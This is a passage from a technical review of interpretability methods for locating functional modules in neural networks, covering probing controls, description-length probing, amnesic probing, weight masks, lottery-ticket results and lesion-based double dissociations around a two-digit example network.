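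A probe on module 1 could predict the second digit partly from the first, because the 2021 data exclude two second digits for each first digit. Shuffling the second digits among pairs with the same first digit would show how much this helps the probe.

A control score is an estimate, so subtracting it adds noise. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, probed language models for signs that they had seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe can tell two sets of questions apart by their topic or style, so the method subtracts a baseline to correct for such differences. Across different random splits of the data, this baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance variation in the test. Accounting for this extra variation raised the p-value of the only statistically significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

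### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how much a probe has to learn. Suppose that two people both have a module's activations for every image, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first small batch without any help from the activations, at a cost of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per digit. Both people then train the same probe on that batch. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch, so that a digit to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. This is 0.15 bits if p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits if p is 0.1. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and continue until none are left. The total is

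description length = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations),

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over all later labels. The total is small if the probe predicts well after only a few examples. A second version counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and its results followed the same pattern.

Voita and Titov measured description length on ELMo, comparing real part-of-speech labels with the random labels of Hewitt and Liang's control task. In the lowest layer, which represents each word without regard to its sentence, a large probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent). But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. One layer up, the random labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Voita and Titov also trained probes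 with a method that deletes unnecessary units. On the lowest layer, the probe for the real labels kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 214 and 137 for the random labels. Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

Description length can help distinguish a trained module from an untrained one when probes on both score 98 per cent. If the trained module already separates the digits cleanly, a probe should need fewer labelled examples to reach that accuracy, and the labels will take fewer bits to encode. In Voita and Titov's experiments on another set of texts, probes for parts of speech scored 97.8 per cent on a trained layer and 95.7 per cent on one with random weights, but the labels took 192 kilobits to encode with the trained layer and 294 with the random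 one.

When a probe learns a property from few examples, we still need a comparison, because some properties are easy to read from the input itself. A probe on module 1 could probably learn the total amount of ink in the first image from very few examples, even if the network were untrained.

### When the probe is too powerful

Making the probe more powerful does not bring it closer to the truth about the module. A module computes its activations from the network's input, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than the input does:

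information about the answer in the activations ≤ information about the answer in the input.

If different inputs always produce different activations, no information is lost and the two sides are equal. An ideal probe would then do exactly as well as an ideal classifier on the input, so its score would depend on the data and not on the module. In Braun's summary of this argument, which goes back to Pimentel and colleagues and to Voita and Titov, an expressive enough probe recovers anything computable from the input.

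Two different images will hardly ever give module 1 exactly the same 100 activations, so with enough data an ideal probe could identify the first digit from almost any random module. A stronger probe could also distort the result for the second digit, making module 1 look less specialised. A connection from module 2 carries a real number at each time step. Even if the network uses only the sign of that number to signal parity, its size may vary a little from digit to digit, and a strong probe could use this variation to identify the second digit.

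Researchers who use only linear probes may miss some information. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find which other word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. Probes with hidden layers reached 92.3 and 93.9 per cent on this task, while the simplest type reached 89.0. The best probe still had hidden layers after they adjusted all the probes for selectivity, which suggests that the simplest probes missed some of the information present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, advise using simple probes where possible and being cautious when only a nonlinear one succeeds.

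Tests that change a network's activations have a similar problem, although they seem much stricter than probing because the network itself has to produce the predicted output. To check whether a network follows a particular algorithm, a researcher can learn a map between its activations and the algorithm's variables, then change the activations that correspond to one variable and see whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Barez and colleagues report a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, who showed that a complex enough map can match an arbitrary network, even one with random weights, to any algorithm. With such a map, a researcher could find a parity variable in a two-digit network that had never learned about parity, so the finding would be meaningful only if the map were simple enough to fail on a random network.

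### Information that the network does not use

Even a simple, selective probe shows only that information is present. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave language models a list pairing names with tasks, then distracting text, then a question about one of the names. A fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model answered correctly 61 per cent of the time. When the model was wrong, a probe on its hidden state still identified the correct task in 95.3 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing among the six tasks on the list.

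A model's output scores can still carry the correct answer when the model answers wrongly, so a wrong answer does not show that the information was lost between the hidden state and the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a small example. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and a model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The model chooses the higher score, so it always answers A, but the correct answer can always be read from B's score. When they compared a probe on the hidden state with one on the model's output scores, they detected no advantage for the hidden state on the fully trained model's errors, although the test was small. Something similar could happen in the two-digit network. On the pair 0 and 3, module 2's readout should outweigh module 1's, but the value for 0 may still be the highest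 of module 1's low values.

One way to test whether a network uses information is to remove it and let the network continue. Elazar and colleagues introduced this in 2021 as amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe as follows. A researcher trains a linear probe to detect a property with two values, such as odd and even. The probe's weights, w, define a direction in the space of activations, and the researcher subtracts the part of the activations h that lies along it:

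new h = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

For example, if h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), the new h is (1, −1). The probe's weighted sum is now zero, as it would be for any original h. Other directions may carry the same property, so the researcher can train another probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat. If the network's output then gets much worse, the removed information probably contributed to that output.

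In the two-digit network, removing parity from module 1's hidden state should cause errors in when module 2 answers. But odd and even digits also differ in shape, so removing the direction that best separates them could make it harder for the network to distinguish a 3 from an 8, and some of the resulting errors would be unrelated to parity. An unchanged output would not prove that the network does not use parity, because the information could remain in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, or reach the output by another route.

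### Abilities that probes do not find

A probe can also miss an answer that the network can produce. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested six language models on twelve simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the first letter of a word. For each task, Nadaf took a model's average activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracted its average activations on prompts without them. Adding this difference to the activations on a new prompt can steer the model into doing the task without examples.

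Nadaf then looked for the correct answer in the activations of the unsteered model. The main method, the logit lens, applies the model's final readout to earlier layers and so requires no training. A task counted as decodable if, at some layer, the correct next token (a word or part of a word) was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10 per cent of cases. It counted as steerable if the steered model succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both steerable and decodable, 10 were only steerable and 3 were only decodable. In one of the most extreme cases, a steered model named the right capital 88 per cent of the time, but the logit lens found it in 5.6 per cent of cases.

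The information might have been present in a form the model's readout could not decode, so Nadaf also trained nonlinear probes, each with a control task. These found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. Without the controls, the probes would have seemed to do better. On the task of naming an object's colour, they ranked the correct answer in their top ten at least 82 per cent of the time on every model, but probes trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, because there are few common colours and a probe can list them whatever the object.

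The five remaining cases are suggestive, but the scoring may explain some of the gap. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in a continuation of a few tokens, while the logit lens and the probes were scored only on the next token. For capitals, the logit lens did best at the last layer, where it gives the model's own prediction of the next token, but its score stayed below 8 per cent even after successful steering. The probes also had fewer than 100 training examples for each task, and Nadaf acknowledges that a larger probe might find more.

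Nadaf interprets steering as providing an instruction that later layers carry out, so the answer need not exist anywhere before the model receives that instruction. This is a reason to be careful with low probing scores on modules. Module 1 might be able to compute a result when module 2 sends the right signal, but a probe trained on examples without that signal would find nothing.

### Probing a network that changes

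A probe is fitted to one set of weights. Suppose further training made two units in module 1 swap roles, along with all their connections inside the network. The module would work exactly as before, but the old probe would read the wrong units and make mistakes. A new probe fitted after the swap would do as well as the old one did before it.

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured this effect in a language model during reinforcement learning on coding problems. They used the same kind of test as before, with pairs listed in the prompt. The accuracy of a probe trained at the start and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When they trained a new probe at each stage, accuracy fell only to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the loss.

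The frozen probe alone would have led to an overestimate of how much information the model had lost. The fall that remains after refitting may mean that the model lost some of the information, or that it stored it in a way that is harder for a linear probe to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their comparison cannot separate the two. In another measurement during reinforcement learning on code, they found no clear trend in the accuracy of refitted probes, even though the model's own accuracy fell from 59 to 51 per cent.

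The same choice arises if a researcher retrains module 1 to work without module 2. A probe fitted before the retraining may fail afterwards even if the module still separates the digits perfectly, while a probe fitted afterwards may detect an ability that the retraining created. Testing both probes on the retrained module shows how much of any lost accuracy can be recovered by fitting a new probe.

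## Selecting weights without changing them

A weight mask is a pattern of zeros and ones that deletes some of a network's weights and leaves the others at their trained values. Unlike a probe, it adds no new weights, which may do part of the sub-task themselves. To find out how a network recognises the first digit, a researcher can search for a mask that keeps only the weights needed for that, then check where those weights are and what else they can do.

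### How a mask is learned

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network and give each weight w a trainable score l. The score sets the probability of keeping the weight:

probability of keeping w = σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l)).

A score of 0 means an even chance. All scores start at about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9. At each training step, the researchers draw a random mask from these probabilities:

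s = σ( (l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ )

b = 1 if s > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

masked weight = w × b.

U₁ and U₂ are new random numbers between 0 and 1, and the constant τ is 1. The term containing U₁ and U₂ makes b equal 1 with probability σ(l).

Training adjusts a score by calculating how a tiny change in it would affect the error. But b jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in l usually does nothing. The standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, is to run the network with b but calculate the adjustment as if b were s, which changes smoothly. Training then reduces

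error on the sub-task + α × (sum of all scores).

The second term is a penalty that pushes every score down at the same rate, so a score stays high only if losing its weight would increase the error. After training the mask, the researchers keep the weights with scores above 0 and delete the rest. To choose α, they train a mask on the whole task, raise α until accuracy starts to fall, and lower it slightly. If α is too small, unnecessary weights survive and modules seem to overlap more than they do. If it is too large, the mask loses weights that the sub-task needs.

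Masks have to be binary because continuous ones could rescale the weights. Training could then turn a weight of 0.8 into anything from 0 to 0.8, and the result might compute a function that the original network did not. But deleting weights can also change a function. Suppose a unit has weights of 1 and −1 and responds when its weighted sum exceeds 0.5. With inputs of 0 or 1, it responds only if the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Without the second weight, it responds whenever the first input is 1.

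In the two-digit network, a mask also determines which connections from module 2 are kept. Training the mask can keep a connection if module 1 would malfunction without it, so unfamiliar zero inputs are less of a problem than when a researcher cuts every connection at once. The drawback is that the mask is fitted to the sub-task.

### Specialising and reusing

Csordás and colleagues look for specialisation and reuse. A network specialises if it uses different weights for very different functions, and it reuses weights if it uses the same ones each time it performs the same function. They treat both properties as matters of degree.

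To test for specialisation, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and two extra inputs indicated which operation to perform. One network was feedforward, so signals pass through its layers once. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its hidden state retains. They then trained one mask on additions only and another on multiplications only.

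Each mask scored 100 per cent on its own operation. In the feedforward network, the addition mask scored 0 per cent on multiplication, and the multiplication mask scored 1 per cent on addition. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The two masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers.

The feedforward network with the addition mask usually added the numbers even when the input called for multiplication, whereas the masked LSTM tended to give answers that matched neither operation. Training a mask only on additions does not favour keeping the weights that detect which operation the input calls for. Losing those weights might account for some of the feedforward network's failure, even if many of the weights for multiplying remained.

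Inverting the mask is a stricter test, because it deletes the selected weights and keeps the rest. If addition has its own weights, a network without them should still be able to multiply. With the addition mask inverted, the feedforward network scored 69 per cent on multiplication and 13 per cent on addition, but the LSTM scored only 6 and 2 per cent. With the multiplication mask inverted, neither network scored above 20 per cent on either operation. The networks therefore specialised to some extent, but the two operations also depended on some of the same weights.

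To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each pair. A single adder could serve both pairs. The feedforward network received one pair at a time because it could not use the same weights for two different sums at once. In the LSTM results below, the network received both pairs together.

| Network | Weights kept | Pair 1 (%) | Pair 2 (%) |
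|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Mask for pair 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Feedforward | Inverse of that mask | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | Inverse in hidden layers only | 7 | 62 |
| LSTM | Mask for pair 1 | 100 | 1 |
| LSTM | Inverse of that mask | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | Inverse in hidden layers only | 16 | 97 |

Guessing scores 1 per cent. The mask for pair 1 was bound to fail on pair 2, because the connections to pair 2's outputs do not help with pair 1 and so training had no need to keep them. For the rows marked "hidden layers only", the researchers avoided this problem by applying a mask trained on both sums to the input and output layers. The two sums still relied on largely separate hidden weights.

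However, the networks with inverted hidden layers scored around 90 per cent on both pairs when the input and output layers were left completely unmasked. The hidden layers apparently contained spare weights that could also perform the sub-tasks. A mask therefore identifies one set of weights that is sufficient for a sub-task, and there may be others.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on which function the network computes. Addition and multiplication shared weights near their common inputs and outputs, while two identical additions with separate inputs and outputs shared few. They argue that this is because a shared adder needs data routed to it from different places, and ordinary weights cannot easily route data without also transforming it. They also checked that their method could detect sharing. After they copied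 the input and output weights of one addition to the other, which made the two additions indistinguishable within the hidden layers, the masks overlapped almost completely in those layers.

The amount of overlap between two masks depends on the measure. One measure divides the number of weights both masks keep by the number at least one keeps. When one mask is 3.8 times the size of the other, this cannot exceed 0.26, even if the larger mask contains all of the smaller one. Dividing by the size of the smaller mask would give 1 in that case. Overlap also changes with the size of the network, so Csordás and colleagues rely mainly on changes in accuracy.

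The researchers also found little reuse in other tasks. One network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels in a different order. It had a new first layer for each task and could have reused all the later layers, but it shared less than 20 per cent of its weights while it had spare capacity. Other networks learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. With masks trained on data that left out combinations of "jump" and other words, these networks did badly on those combinations, although they had learned them before masking. Masks trained on easy mathematics problems also reduced accuracy on harder problems of the same kind.

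In an image classifier with ten classes, training a mask on nine of them reduced accuracy on the tenth by 40 to 60 per cent and barely affected the others. Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses some weights for only one class. But the tenth class was never the right answer during mask training, so the mask may have learned to suppress it. They limited this effect by using an output-layer mask trained on all ten classes, but masking in earlier layers could still have helped suppress the tenth class.

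### How much of a mask lies in one module

Béna and Goodman used masks in 2021 to measure where in the two-digit network each sub-task is done. They trained one mask on the whole network to name the first digit and another to name the second. They used no penalty. Instead, only the 5 per cent of weights with the highest scores were active at each step. The metric is

M(module, digit) = selected weights inside the module / all selected weights.

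They then put these values into the specialisation formula they used for bottleneck accuracies. For example, if module 1 contains 90 per cent of the weights selected for the first digit and 20 per cent of those selected for the second, its specialisation is (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.64.

This measure depends on where the selected weights lie, not on how well module 1 names a digit, so a mask that performs poorly could still produce a high value. Béna and Goodman therefore checked that the masks performed well. They selected 5 per cent of the weights because this was the largest share for which all the selected weights lay in the digit's own module when the modules had only one connection in each direction. The top of the scale therefore partly depends on this choice.

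As with module probing, the wiring alone can produce a high value, because a mask has to use module 1's weights to identify the first digit when there are few connections between the modules. Masks on random networks with the same wiring would provide the baseline.

### Masks that work on random weights

The main objection to masks is that training one can produce a working sub-network from a network that has learned nothing. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, trained masks on networks with frozen random weights. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the masked network reached 95.3 per cent accuracy, or 97.8 per cent when they also scaled up the surviving weights in each layer to make up for the deleted ones. The same network with trained weights reached 97.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the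 best masks with rescaling reached 76.5 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for trained weights.

Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training. They noticed that a common pruning method tends to delete weights that were already moving towards zero during training, so it moves them further in the same direction. Setting these weights to zero helped the networks learn, but zeroing weights that had moved away from zero hurt the networks.

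Ramanujan and colleagues designed edge-popup, the mask method Béna and Goodman use, for random networks and introduced it in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). The method keeps updating the scores of deleted weights, so a weight can return if its score rises enough. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) found that edge-popup remained noticeably less accurate than ordinary training on the small datasets it tested. But masks on random weights do best at naming handwritten digits, which is what the sub-tasks in the two-digit network require.

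Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that masks can in principle do almost anything training can. For any target network with l layers and bounded weights, a wide enough random network with 2l layers will almost certainly contain a sub-network that matches the target's output as closely as desired on every input up to a fixed size.

The proof reconstructs the target weight by weight. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.3. The random network has many hidden units between x and the place where the result is needed, and each outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The mask keeps two of these units and deletes all their incoming weights except the one from x:

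- The first unit has an incoming weight of 0.6 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. It contributes 0.5 × 0.6x = 0.3x when x is positive and nothing when x is negative.
- The second has an incoming weight of −0.4 and an outgoing weight of −0.75. It contributes −0.75 × −0.4x = 0.3x when x is negative and nothing when x is positive.

Together, the two units give 0.3x for every x. Any given unit is unlikely to have suitable weights, but a large enough set of random units will almost certainly contain two that come close. Repeating this for every weight in a layer of the target network reproduces that layer using two layers of the random network.

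*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) gives the network width required by the original proof as roughly d⁵l²/ε², where d is the target's width, l its depth and ε the permitted error. For a two-layer target of width 100 and an error of 0.1, that is about four trillion units. The paper reduces the required width to a logarithmic factor times the target's width. It approximates each target weight with a sum of several random weights, which works because even a few weights can be combined in many ways. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) also obtains a logarithmic bound, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) describes extensions to the convolutional networks used for images.

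These theorems show that a good mask exists, but they don't show that training will find it. Malach and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient method can always find the best mask. For a module of 100 units, Zhou and colleagues' experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorems.

Malach and colleagues also proved that deleting whole units is weaker than deleting individual weights. In a large enough network with one hidden layer, deleting units can achieve what training a readout on random units can. A researcher who deletes units therefore faces much the same problem as one who retrains a readout, and deleting individual weights makes the problem worse.

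The usual control is to train masks on random networks too and compare the results. Béna and Goodman report that masks performed substantially better on trained networks, though they give no figures. This shows that trained weights help with naming digits, but the metric measures where the selected weights are, and their locations could be the same in trained and random networks.

Csordás and colleagues argue that a trained network is less likely than an untrained one to contain sub-networks for radically different operations, because training has tuned its parts to the task. They tested whether masks had changed the computation by applying each mask to only the earlier or only the later layers. If a mask had built a new algorithm, the masked layers would probably no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward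 network trained on the double-addition task, though a smaller version did not show the same drop. These results are better evidence that the masks preserved the original computation than a high score with the full mask would be on its own.

### Masks as small probes

A mask can learn much less per weight than ordinary training, because it can only keep or delete each weight. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used this limit to build a probe for BERT, a language model. They trained a mask on BERT's units together with a readout for a grammatical or naming task. For comparison, they trained a probe with one hidden layer and fine-tuned all of BERT's weights. They repeated each test after resetting all the weights to random values.

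| Task | Method | Pre-trained BERT | Random weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 71.5 | 21.9 |
| | Hidden-layer probe | 90.3 | 69.2 | 21.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.7 | 84.4 | 11.3 |
| Grammatical dependencies | Mask | 86.9 | 39.8 | 47.0 |
| | Hidden-layer probe | 76.7 | 42.8 | 33.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.9 | 74.5 | 15.5 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | Mask | 87.9 | 30.8 | 57.1 |
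| | Hidden-layer probe | 84.8 | 53.3 | 31.6 |
| | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 70.1 | 23.6 |

The mask had the largest gain over random weights on all three tasks, although for parts of speech its advantage over the hidden-layer probe was less than one point. Fine-tuning scored highest on pre-trained BERT but also did far better than the other methods on random weights, so its high score is weaker evidence of what BERT had learned.

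Cao and colleagues also counted the bits needed to describe each probe. A mask needs one bit for each keep-or-delete decision. The masked part of BERT has 72 weight matrices, so a mask that kept or deleted whole matrices needed only 72 bits. That mask still did well on parts of speech and dependencies, while the hidden-layer probe's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. The count excludes the readout, which both methods had to train.

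A mask on individual weights would need about 42 million bits for the same model. Masks are therefore low-capacity probes only if each decision covers many weights. Zhou and colleagues' masks, with a separate decision for every weight, had enough capacity to learn digit recognition from scratch.

The location of the surviving weights can also help to distinguish a trained network from a random one. In pre-trained BERT, the surviving weights were concentrated in particular layers. Those for parts of speech were in the lowest layers, those for dependencies were higher, and those for names were higher still. When Cao and colleagues reset BERT's layers but kept its word representations, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers.

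### Looking for subroutines

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) combined masks with removal to test whether networks divide a task into subroutines. In one task, the network sees four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it. The network has to pick the image that breaks this rule. It could use one detector for "inside" and another for "touching", or learn only what the whole combination looks like.

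The researchers trained the network on the full rule, froze its weights, and trained a mask to select weights that detect "inside" whether or not the shapes touch. They then tested the selected weights alone, and the network without them, on two sets of problems. In the first set, the odd image broke only the "inside" part of the rule, and in the second it broke only the "touching" part. If the network has separate subroutines, the selected weights should do better on the first set, and the network without them should do better on the second. If it has learned only the combination, each version should do equally well on both sets.

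They ran the test on image classifiers and on a small version of BERT trained on similar grammar problems. The selected weights always did better on their own subroutine, but the results of removing them were less consistent. In one image task, which combined "touching" with the number of shapes, "touching" seemed to have a module of its own while number did not. Mask size would not have shown this, because in two of the three networks the masks for "touching" kept far more weights than those for number.

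The researchers then repeated the procedure on random networks. Using masks, they again found weights that could do one subroutine and not the other, so the first half of the test did not distinguish trained networks from random ones. When they removed those weights, however, the random image networks fell to chance on both sets of problems, and the random language networks often did better on the subroutine whose weights had been removed.

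Even with this check, three of the six results for ResNet-50, an image network, did not differ significantly from those for random networks, although the results for all four subroutines in the language networks did. The comparison also somewhat favours the trained networks, because Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings on each one and chose the combination that gave the clearest separation after removal. They then used the same settings on the random networks, where a separate search would have been fairer.

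Different training runs may also select different weights. In one ResNet-50, three masks for "inside" overlapped by at least 96 per cent in every layer, but three masks for number overlapped by only 13 to 52 per cent, depending on the layer. Masks for the two different subroutines overlapped even less, which supports the claim that the subroutines are separate. But because the number masks differ so much from each other, no single set of weights can be called the number module.

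Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used a mask to find a sub-network that translated unfamiliar sentence structures better than the whole network did. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to translate English sentences into Japanese. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, they described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The whole network translated 47.0 per cent of the test sentences correctly, while the masked version reached 91.4 per cent and still translated familiar sentences almost perfectly.

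Kumon and Yanaka then erased information about sentence structure from the activations of the masked network. Erasing only the information about phrases describing indirect objects lowered its accuracy, but much less than erasing all information about how words group into phrases. If it had been translating these sentences purely by grammatical rules, the narrower erasure should have reduced its accuracy to zero. They conclude that it also used a shortcut that the network had acquired early in training.

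The mask was trained on other sentences of the new type, while the network's own training had included none. The mask kept roughly half to 70 per cent of the weights in each layer, with a separate decision for each weight, so it could learn a lot itself. Some of the 44-point improvement may therefore have come from training the mask. Applying the same procedure to an untrained Transformer would give a baseline, and training a mask only on familiar sentences would show how much of the improvement depended on training with the new type.

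## Removing the module and measuring the loss

A weight mask can show that some of a network's weights are enough for a sub-task, but other weights might do just as well. Removing a module tests its necessity, measured by how much performance the network loses without it. In an artificial network, researchers usually do this by ablation, which means replacing the module's activity with zero or another value. In the two-digit network, they could hold all of module 1's units at zero and see which answers go wrong.

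### From one deficit to two

The reasoning behind such tests comes from the study of brain damage. Suppose a patient can no longer do task 1 but can still do task 2. This is called a single dissociation. It is weak evidence that the damaged area served only task 1, because task 1 may be more demanding. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a person with a damaged knee who can walk but cannot run. Walking needs the knee too, but running puts more strain on it.

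A double dissociation requires a second patient with the opposite deficit. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two people with reading disorders, CAV and PW. CAV could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. Neither kind of word can simply be harder than the other, since each patient did better on a different kind.

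Even this pattern can come from a single shared system. Suppose mild damage leaves a patient with 80 per cent on task 1 and 60 per cent on task 2, while heavier damage of the same kind leaves another with 20 and 40 per cent. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first is better than the second at both. This could happen if performance on task 1 drops little with mild damage and then collapses with heavier damage. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. Researchers can exclude it only if each patient also outperforms the other on one of the tasks, as CAV did on abstract words and PW did on concrete ones.

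### Silencing one module of the two-digit network

Béna and Goodman used a version of this test in their 2025 paper. They freeze the trained network and train one new readout that receives both modules' hidden states and names the digits. They then mask one module's entire state and measure the loss of accuracy on each digit. Module 1 counts as specialised in the first digit if masking it sharply reduces accuracy on the first digit but not on the second.

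Suppose the readout names each digit correctly 98 per cent of the time. With module 1 masked, its accuracy falls to 10 per cent on the first digit and 80 per cent on the second. After the same rescaling for chance as in module probing, the losses are 0.98 and 0.20, so module 1's specialisation is 0.78.

Like probing, this test relies on a trained component, the shared readout, which learned to name digits after the main training, with both modules active. If both modules encode the first digit but it is slightly easier to read from module 1, the readout may give almost no weight to the copy in module 2. Masking module 1 would then sharply lower the score, even though another readout could have found the digit in module 2. If one module or the other were sometimes masked during the readout's training, the readout would probably learn to use both copies, and the measured specialisation would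 fall.

The readout has also never received zeros from half of its inputs. Some of the 18-point loss on the second digit could come from this disruption, even if module 1 contained no information about that digit.

The measured loss also depends on when the mask is applied. If the researcher masks module 1 only when the readout receives its state, module 2 still receives module 1's signals throughout the run. If the researcher masks module 1 at every time step, module 2 must work without those signals, which is closer to a lesion.

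As with probing and weight masks, the wiring alone can produce a high value, so this test also needs an untrained baseline.

### What a loss can mean

Even a large and selective loss does not show that the module performed the sub-task, because the module may only have passed on something that another part needed. Suppose the two-digit network had an extra group of units that copied the first image and sent it to module 1. Removing these units would reduce naming the first digit to chance and leave naming the second unaffected. If the network had a similar group for the second image, a researcher would find a perfect double dissociation between the two groups, even though neither group recognises digits.

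Removal also changes the signals that the remaining parts receive. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* warns that adding or removing activity may force a brain into a state that does not occur naturally, and advises caution about claims of necessity. Temporarily silencing Nif in songbirds probably had this effect. In an artificial network, replacing the removed activity with something more realistic than zero can reduce this problem.

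Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, examined how far the effects of damage spread. They simulated lesions in a network based on the known connections between the thalamus and the cortex, recorded where activity fell, and applied the conventional types of inference to the results. All of them, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. In a much simpler network that controlled orienting, they could use a more formal method to recover reliable information from lesions. Knowing the connections was necessary for this but not sufficient.

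Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip used in early Atari consoles, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some transistors stopped only one game, which might suggest that they are specialised for that game.

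Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, and a game may fail because it uses a circuit that the other two do not need, though a fourth game might. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. This is a reason to score the two-digit network on naming each digit separately, as Béna and Goodman do, as well as on the parity task. But even if removing a module impairs only one of the two or three tasks tested, the loss may not be specific to one function.

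### Double dissociations without separate modules

The microprocessor's parts have functions, but not the ones a researcher might infer from the games. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) questioned whether a double dissociation requires separate parts. He studied a network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings. Letter units activate a layer of hidden units, which activate 98 units for features of meaning. These meaning units then activate units for speech sounds. "Clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and correct an approximate meaning until it matches that of a known word. The network learned 40 words, some concrete and some abstract, and the concrete words had more features of meaning.

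Removing connections from the letters to the hidden units mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* that concrete words have more features, so they make better use of the clean-up connections and depend less on the direct ones. Both kinds of word pass through both sets of connections, so neither set is a module for one kind.

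Bullinaria argues that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections contribute to different degrees to reading abstract and concrete words, and the lesion results reflect this difference. If functional specialisation is a matter of degree, Plaut's network has some, but it would be a mistake to infer that it reads the two kinds of word with separate mechanisms.

In another example, McClelland and Lupyan trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs, and it learned both regular verbs and exceptions perfectly. When they removed 80 per cent of the connections before training, it got 75 per cent of regular verbs and 22 per cent of exceptions right. Separately, they kept the network intact but deleted the regular ending from 60 per cent of its training examples, to imitate a child who often fails to hear it. That network got 38 per cent of regular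 verbs and 97 per cent of exceptions right. The two conditions form a clear double dissociation, although the normal network handles all verbs with one system.

Small networks can also produce double dissociations by accident. A unit's output depends on a sum of many contributions, and some may be larger than the sum. If contributions of 5 and −4 add up to 1, removing the first changes the total to −4 and probably reverses the answer. Bullinaria trained networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same task and found many contributions larger than the total in the smaller network, but very few in the larger one. He concludes that networks may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before such artefacts disappear.

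Bullinaria and Chater found that double dissociations turned into single ones as networks grew larger and spread their processing over more units. Bullinaria later found that general damage to a large, fully distributed network could still produce a strong double dissociation between frequent items that break a rule and rare items that follow it. Using a large network therefore does not fully rule out misleading double dissociations.

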